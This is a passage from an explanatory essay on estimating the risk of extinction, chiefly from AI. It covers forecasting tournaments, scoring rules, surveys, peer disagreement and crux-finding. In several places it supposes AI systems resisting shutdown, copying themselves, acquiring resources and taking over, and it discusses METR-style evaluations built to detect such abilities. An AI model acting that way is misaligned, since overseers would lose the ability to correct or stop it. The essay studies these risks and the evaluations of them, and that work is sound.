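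Johnson proposes that judges examine what they can assess, such as who wrote the report, what its authors stood to gain, how their colleagues treat dissent, and how many judgement calls the argument requires. A short argument leaves less room for bias than a long one. Judges could also compare what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from black holes "essentially nonexistent", but when writing about the financial crisis, she said that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest.

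These questions are a sensible way to judge P(not-A), the chance that the report is wrong, but they help much less in estimating P(X | not-A), the chance of disaster if it is wrong. Johnson borrows the error rates from *Probing the Improbable* and suggests that a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of a flawed assessment makes up most of the upper bound on the risk. That chance would be the actual risk only if every flaw meant disaster, and Johnson accepts that a flawed report doesn't make the collider dangerous. In the United States, judges may never consider the question, because the laws on suing federal agencies make it easy for courts to avoid reviewing an agency's own experiments.

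### Would the same reasoning forbid dropping a pencil?

No one can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If a small chance of error is enough to make an experiment too dangerous, it seems that people should never drop a pencil, or do anything else. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. The two dangers cancel out, leaving no reason to prefer one action to the other.

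Defenders of the Large Hadron Collider used a similar joke. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed said there was a minuscule chance that the collider would make dragons that might eat us up, because quantum mechanics gives almost anything some chance of happening. Johnson calls this a straw man. The critics had described a particular way the collider might make a black hole, but nobody had described how it might make dragons.

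The reply works for pencils, but it limits what the formula can show about colliders. A flaw in a safety argument is alarming only if there is some separate reason to take the danger seriously. If P(X | not-A) in the worked example were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be about two in a billion, only twice the reported figure. Physicists who have several unrelated reasons to think strangelets are very unlikely can therefore accept the formula and still hardly worry. Ord and colleagues answer that a very low value for P(X | not-A) needs an argument of its own, and they did not think CERN's safety report should settle the question. That seems fair, provided the critics also defend the values they use.

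### Whether the correction runs both ways

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong lowers very high estimates of risk as well as raising very low ones. Suppose extinction by AI is 99.9% likely if a particular argument is sound. A reader thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, and that the risk is 5% if it is. The reader's estimate should then be 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 81%. This raises the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 5.

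Allowing for this chance changes estimates in the middle much less. If someone thinks there is an even chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound, and that the risk is 0.1% if it is, his 5% estimate falls to about 2.6%. Someone who is 90% sure that it is unsound still gets about 0.6%. To reach one in a million, a sceptic has to be nearly certain that the argument is unsound and also think that the risk is negligible if it is.

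Much of the disagreement about AI is over how large the risk would be if the argument for danger failed. Sceptics would then treat extinction by machines like any other disaster that has never happened. Many people who worry about AI think that building something more capable than people would be risky even if nobody could say exactly how it would go wrong. The formula can't settle which starting point is better, but it does show that a critic who finds a flaw in the other side's argument still has to estimate the risk without that argument.

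The chance of error is itself a guess and could be wrong. Ord and colleagues apply this problem to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the reported risk, so even readers who strongly doubt the method have to make a large correction. The size of that correction remains uncertain, because the one in a million comes from two illustrative guesses of 1 in 1,000, and changing either guess by a factor of ten changes the result by about the same factor.

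### Making a mistake less likely

A second, independent argument can help a great deal. If two such arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a mistake, the chance that both fail can't be lower than that. Kent warned about this in the Brookhaven case, where the limits from the Moon and the stars relied partly on theory, so an error in the theory could have undermined them as well.

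Ord and colleagues single out the 2008 work on black holes by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano as a good example of arguments in layers. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would decay almost immediately. If that is wrong, the black hole would probably also be unable to lose its electric charge, because, according to Ellis and colleagues, black holes would lose charge by a process very similar to the one that makes them decay. Similar black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If this second argument is also wrong, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

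Laboratories can also appoint two teams to look for mistakes, one arguing that the experiment is safe and the other that it is dangerous. The teams keep criticising each other's work and revising their models. Kent wrote his 2000 paper as a volunteer for the second team. He argued that such work should start long before an experiment and include experts with no stake in it. Having other people redo the calculations from the beginning would also help, since four engineering reviews at the Large Hadron Collider missed a simple imbalance of forces that made a magnet unit explode during a test in 2007.

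Finally, an argument about a catastrophe may predict something harmless that people can check. Ellis and colleagues noted that a thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for a first test of the furnace model, and planned to make it one of the first uses of the new collider's data. A model of large disasters may also predict how often small ones should occur. But such a test covers only part of the argument. The collisions could show whether the furnace model still holds at higher energies, but not what charge a strangelet would have if one formed.

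## Collecting and weighing expert judgement

People who work through the same comparisons, steps and possible mistakes reach very different estimates of the risk. Other people's estimates are evidence to consider alongside one's own, because some of those people know more about AI and others have a long record of judging uncertain events well. How much their answers should count depends on how they reached them, who chose to answer, and whether they were all repeating the same few sources.

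### The 2022 tournament

Before 2022, people who wanted a number for existential risk often quoted Toby Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice*. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of several figures in section 2, many people answered the same carefully defined questions. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said the organisers spent about six months on the definitions alone (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

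The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. From June to October 2022 they went through four stages. First, they wrote down their forecasts and reasons alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each had both. Finally, every team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners received cash.

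These were the median answers at the end:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Any cause kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids, lead to extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
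| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in that subject, about thirty people for AI and about ten for nuclear war. The row on natural causes suggests that experts are not simply more alarmed about everything, a possibility Karger had considered. The two groups agreed almost exactly when both could start from a record of asteroid impacts, but the experts' estimates of extinction were about eight times as high when there was no such record.

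Estimates also vary widely within each group. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. So you can infer rather little about someone's estimate of the risk from the fact that they are an AI expert.

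### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting contests normally reward accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probabilities with what happened. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 from saying so. Saying 90% instead gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

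The organisers set money aside to reward answers in this way in 2024 and 2030. That wouldn't work for 2100, because few people will think harder today for a small prize at the end of the century, and nobody would be left to pay it after an extinction.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters on questions whose answers cannot be checked. Skilled forecasters are divided into two groups that cannot see each other's answers, and each person is paid according to how close they come to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to research the question properly and get near the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to research it properly too.

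Rewarding people for giving matching answers can produce careless estimates. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these would win, and nobody gains by departing from what the others write. The lazy answers no longer win if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and if everyone who does it would reach the same answer.

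Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions whose answers the team could later check. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third were rewarded under an ordinary scoring rule, and a third were rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. The team then had superforecasters use the method to estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Those estimates can't be checked against later death counts, because nobody can observe the same epidemic both with and without a policy.

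This is decent evidence that the reward makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because the method assumes that people who do the work will converge. Participants in the tournament worked for months and did not converge. Correctly predicting the superforecasters' median shows that you understand superforecasters, but they may all be wrong about the risk.

In the tournament, people gave their own view of each long-term risk without reward, and separately earned rewards for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. Karger says the published report concentrates on the unrewarded views.

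The people who were best at predicting other people's estimates also gave lower estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the top fifth of superforecasters at this task gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. This favours the sceptics if skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting the world, but the experts' figure comes from only five people. The superforecasters also scored better because they were good at predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They belong to a small community whose members had discussed forecasting for years, which gave them an advantage unrelated to AI.

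### Why so few people changed their minds

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, so they moved slightly away from the experts. The experts' median was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times as high after four months of argument.

Even the experts' shift may not have come from persuasion. Karger notes that AI safety was attracting more attention at the time, which may have reassured people. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

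Some participants blamed the format. One spent about ninety minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, waited more than a week for comments, and by then had forgotten the details. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw some excellent exchanges and others that went nowhere, such as when an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would reply that it was only one philosopher's opinion.

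Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result can prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

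This fits their explanation, but it fits others too. Someone who honestly expects a danger to appear only once AI systems become much more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. People of all opinions also tend to assume that others think as they do. Better conditions for debate might have helped, but the 2023 follow-up study, described in the next section, gave both sides more time and still found little convergence.

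### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

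Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters had given the four outcomes studied, this one and the results on three standard tests of AI ability, an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

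The experts' advantage on AI doesn't establish that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. Part of that advantage may have been a general optimism about technology that happened to suit the subject, because they expected fast progress in other technologies too. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more.

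The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress also explains only part of the gap. Even when they assumed, as in section 2, that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was only 1%, while the experts' was 6%. A superforecaster who now expects AI sooner would have good reason to raise their estimate, but could still put the risk well below the experts' figure. As in section 4, most of the disagreement is about what happens after such systems exist.

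Across all participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. But the questions were poorly suited to showing which side had better judgement, because the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar short-term forecasts, as Karger had already noticed. More questions resolve in 2030, and some of these should separate the groups better. For example, superforecasters saw a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

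### Newer estimates from people

The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, so its forecasts are old for this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer ones, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. If AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 10%. In the rapid case, the median for a catastrophe from any cause is 15%.

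Both AI figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed of progress. The panel has different members, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried. The fivefold difference between the scenarios can't be attributed to speed alone, because someone who imagines rapid progress may also imagine careless companies or an arms race. But many respondents explained that speed itself would matter because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

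The panel's answers on smaller disasters are more surprising. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62% and the general public 35%. So superforecasters aren't complacent about AI in general. Some respondents expected disasters of this size to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about this when discussing the fifth premise.

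Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people but ask much less of each one. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% (Section 2). Kauk reports that the 1,321 answers to that question had a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could truthfully report either that half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or less, or that their average estimate was about one in six.

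About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and at least half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more. Nobody knows what the rest think, so the share of all the researchers contacted who would put it that high could be anywhere from about 8%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower figure, to over 90%, if none would have. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but a larger survey with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

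### Whether 241 language models hold 241 opinions

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. Most models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

Agreement among many sources is strong evidence only if they could have been wrong independently. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. For 241 models, that is about two independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and about 1.1 if it is 0.9. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, but the models learned from much of the same text, and their developers trained them in similar ways.

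Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models' answers are independent judgements, and they do look like repetitions of human estimates. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The models' median of 10% matches neither the median nor the mean of the researchers' survey, but Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" and Ord gave it for AI in *The Precipice*. It is also a convenient round number. Giving the models more time to reason hardly changed their best guess, which is odd if they were working out the risk from the facts.

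However, the more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. Kauk calculates that a typical model's answer rises from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Perhaps the higher estimates reflect a better analysis of the danger, or more information about what such systems can do. But they may also reflect more of what worried specialists have written. Researchers could test this by training models on text without any published estimates and seeing whether the pattern persists. Until someone does that, it seems fair to treat all 241 answers as roughly one more summary of what people have written.

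Someone who asks several AI systems for an estimate and gets about 10% each time could easily believe that specialists agree, when the researchers' answers range from 0% to 100%.

A different use of AI could provide better evidence. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters. The smallest would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. The forecasters put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. These figures don't contradict the 10% in Kauk's study, which had no deadline and included disempowerment.

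This design lets people check the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. A forecaster who is reliable about thousand-death accidents has earned some trust about worse ones. How much trust is unclear, for the same reason that titotal distrusted the curve that ran from ordinary terrorist attacks to extinction.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

The obvious approach is to trust people who have been right before. Superforecasters have a better general record than experts, but it comes from short-term political and economic questions. Experts know more about a field that is changing quickly. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be far too high or far too low.

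People with good forecasting records also disagree. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that thirteen members of Samotsvety, the forecasting group from section 3, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, but 25% is still far higher than the superforecasters' figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that a track record cannot show who is right about very rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The first forecaster always states the true probability. The second also knows it but never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% for an event with a one in a million chance. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make before there was a 95% chance that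 the first had the better score.

With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart. They differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, the second loses 0.00003 points on average, or 0.0000003 over all the questions. Luck moves the score on a single question by around 0.3. Its effect on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes a trillion of them to bring 0.3 down to 0.0000003. Another common rule, the logarithmic score, depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes the second forecaster's habit more heavily, but still requires about a hundred million forecasts.

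A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The difference matters because a government might reasonably act on a 1% risk and ignore one that is one in a million.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also call this kind of overestimation "empirically undetectable", which is too strong. Their numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A simpler test is to check how often events happen when a forecaster gives them a 1% chance. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A forecaster who gave all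 300 a 1% chance and saw none happen has probably been guessing too high.

Karger's colleagues have begun to run such tests by studying how people estimate rare events with known frequencies, such as unusual causes of death. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After learning that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20. One guess can't show how people in general err, but it does show that estimates of rare events can be too low as well as too high.

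The thought experiment shows that if people had overestimated the risk from AI, their scores on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal it. It doesn't show that anyone has. The essay's other objection is stronger. Skill at forecasting bee stings or elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction, and no number of such questions will remove that doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance at all receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who gives 1% to an event that never happens loses almost nothing. They conclude that an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of their range. But suppose a forecaster thinks that 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be the right figure. The answer with the best expected score is the average, about 0.5%. This is much closer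 to the higher figure, but it is also the right probability to act on, for the reason given in section 4.

### Who answers, and who has already left

People's beliefs about a technology can influence whether they become experts in it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many AI researchers chose their field because they believed AI could change the world, and people who think a technology is that powerful will more readily believe it could do terrible harm. Among people who work on AI safety, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment.

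The tournament had this problem too. Its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about existential risk. A reader of the announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters.

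Some of the selection may have worked the other way. Karger suspects that the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend dozens of hours forecasting them, which would make the experts' median too low. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Their absence would make the superforecasters' median too high. If both effects were strong, the real gap between the two groups is wider than the gap in the table.

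Having cared about a subject before studying it is not enough reason to dismiss an expert. Most seismologists probably thought earthquakes were important before they knew much about them. But earthquakes happen often enough to show when a seismologist has exaggerated. People who exaggerate or underestimate the risk of extinction have no comparable evidence to check their estimates against, so their starting opinions may last much longer.

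Selection also occurs as people work through an argument. People who worry about AI sometimes say that the critics haven't engaged with the arguments, and that most people who have engaged with them end up concerned. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out in a blog post, *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, that people who find an early step unconvincing tend to stop there, so those who reach the end are mostly people who found every step plausible.

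Suppose a thousand people start reading a ten-step argument, and at each step a fifth of the remaining readers are unconvinced and give up. About 107 people finish, and all of them accept the conclusion. They can truthfully say that everyone who has studied the whole argument agrees with it. They could say the same if the argument were worthless, as long as each step persuaded four readers out of five.

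People concerned about these risks can reasonably reply that a reader who gave up at the second step has judged that step but not the other eight. We therefore can't count all 893 who left as rejecting the whole argument. Many of them may have left for a poor reason, such as the conclusion sounding like science fiction. The same selection affects sceptical essays, because people who find them unconvincing stop reading them, so their regular readers mostly agree with them.

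It is more useful to ask the people who left which step they found unconvincing, and to check whether specialists in that step share the objection, than to count the people who remain. It also helps to find people who had a reason to continue whether or not they were convinced. The tournament's superforecasters are a fair example. Most of them stayed to the end and had a cash incentive to argue well, but they still rejected the experts' estimates. This is evidence that informed people can reject the argument, though some of the superforecasters engaged with it only briefly.

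### When equals disagree

Suppose two people still disagree, and neither can point to any reason to think the other is less reliable. Philosophers call them epistemic peers, meaning that they have about the same evidence and judge it about equally well.

In David Christensen's standard example, two friends decide to split a restaurant bill equally, and each works out the share in their head. One gets $43 and the other $45. They are peers in this task, since they have done it many times and neither makes more mistakes than the other. Nearly everyone agrees that both should become much less confident, and that it would be strange for the first friend to say, "I got $43, so you must be wrong." Conciliationists hold that peers should also move towards each other's views in other disagreements. Adam Elga defended a strong version in which you give your peer's opinion the same weight as your own.

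Other philosophers think it is sometimes right to stand firm. Thomas Kelly argues that what you should believe depends on what the evidence supports, as well as on what people think about it. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other didn't, the first had better reasons from the start, and the disagreement doesn't erase them. But being wrong feels the same as being right. Conciliationists therefore say that to stand firm, you need a reason to distrust the other person that doesn't depend on the disputed question. Otherwise anybody could dismiss every critic simply for disagreeing.

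Even conciliationists don't always move halfway towards the other person's view. If you are splitting a bill and your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can be fairly sure that your friend made the mistake. Some sceptics similarly think a 10% risk of extinction is so absurd that it discredits the method behind it. But your friend's answer contradicts a total that you can both read on the bill, while nothing that both sides accept so directly contradicts a 10% risk of extinction, or a risk of one in a million.

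Elga also argued that in disputes such as the one over abortion, the two sides usually disagree about many related moral questions. Each thinks the other has been wrong again and again, so neither has to regard the other as a peer. Similarly, tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological threats, which may reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. Sceptics may therefore think that concerned participants exaggerate every danger, and concerned participants may think that sceptics underrate them all.

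That gives each side a weak excuse to stand firm. Neither has a record of correct extinction forecasts, and each judges the other by their answers to the questions they dispute. When two people have comparable knowledge and have listened to each other, it seems more reasonable for both to move at least part of the way toward the other's view.

How far each side should move toward the other's estimate is less obvious than when two people disagree about a restaurant bill. The midpoint between the tournament's 3% and 0.38% is 1.7% using the ordinary average, but 1.1% using the geometric mean. And if one side consists of fifty people who all learned the argument from the same book, their number adds little because their opinions aren't independent. For the same reason, 241 language models may count as only one or two opinions.

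People who adjust their estimates to allow for what others think should report both the adjusted estimate and the one that their own reading of the arguments supports. The unadjusted estimate gives other people new information. If everyone publishes only adjusted estimates, a newcomer who averages ten of them may be counting the same original opinion ten times.

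## Finding what would change each side's mind

To learn why their estimates differ, people can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the disputed claim. Moving partway toward someone else's estimate doesn't reveal the reason. Suppose a sceptic would become far more worried after seeing an AI system resist being shut down, and a concerned person would relax after several years without seeing one do so. They can then watch for such cases instead of repeating their arguments.

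### How much a crux is worth

A good crux has an uncertain answer, and that answer would make a real difference. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who sees a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This person thinks that a certain event, such as a breakthrough in controlling AI, has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighting each result by its probability gives back the original estimate:

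0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

This has to be true of anyone whose beliefs are consistent. If the average were 30%, the person would expect to be more worried later, and so should be more worried today. Nobody can therefore count on a crux to move someone in a particular direction. The person in the example will probably become slightly more worried, but that is balanced by a smaller chance of becoming much less worried.

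The same rule limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, because any higher chance would make the average of their possible future estimates exceed 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues rate a crux by its value of information, which is how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. They base this on the logarithmic score from section 6. Under that score, someone who gives an event a probability of p expects a penalty of

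H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected penalty is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. For the person at 25%, it is 0.562. It would fall to 0.232 if the crux event happened and rise to 0.608 if it didn't, for a probability-weighted average of 0.533. The crux is therefore worth the difference, 0.029. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole 0.562, so the crux is worth about 5% as much, even though it might cut the person's estimate by three quarters.

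A shocking event can be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. One question in the study was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second about ten times as bad. If both happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave this only a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. Listing them is useful because people can agree in advance on what would alarm them, but these events are unlikely to settle the argument.

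### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

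The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and in fortnightly video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

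By the end, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, so little of the change can be credited to the sceptics' arguments.

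Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough to understand each other's arguments. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did. For example, the concerned knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, and the sceptics knew why the concerned expected AI systems to seek power. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in the report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since a person can summarise an argument without thinking hard about whether it might be right.

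The two sides also expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little of their disagreement. No single question accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of it, and six questions had no value for the median participant on either side. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before their release. However, nobody asked how participants would react if several surprising things happened together, which might explain more.

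The most informative questions also differed between the groups. The sceptics cared about the development of lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power. The concerned cared more about whether researchers would find a way to make AI systems safe. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers said their estimates had halved, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw such a change as a sign that new evidence had turned up, and trusted only people who reasoned as they did to recognise it.

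The groups also had different expectations about the longer term. They came closer together when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause at least one of them:

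| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.) Both groups were also about 90% confident that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics explained that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful systems widely.

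So part of the dispute is about when things will go wrong. That is still a large disagreement, since four extra centuries would give people far more time to find and fix problems. The groups also disagreed about this century. The concerned put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. The argument about whether a few people could survive on remote islands therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

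The remaining explanation was that the groups disagree about more than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that reality rarely follows a theory, while the concerned were more willing to trust an argument with several untested steps. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For sceptics, it was that humanity would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, and for the concerned, it was that people would go on living safely alongside machines much cleverer than themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on what the organisers noticed in the discussions, since they didn't measure these attitudes separately.

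People may also be unable to predict how they would react to future events. In their ten-minute forecasts, the concerned said that the pair of AI disasters described above would raise their median estimate to 37%. When they spent an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, lower than where they started. They expected new AI policies to make little difference to their views, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had started paying attention.

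### The question that mattered to both sides

One question did matter to both groups: would METR or a similar project conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. The median concerned participant put the chance of such a conclusion at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%.

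Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's "value of discrimination", the expected reduction in the disagreement between two people. They did this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of the pairs, one of the two versions of the METR question was the best available.

The median pair consisted of a sceptic whom the report calls Blake and a concerned participant whom it calls Yael:

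| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

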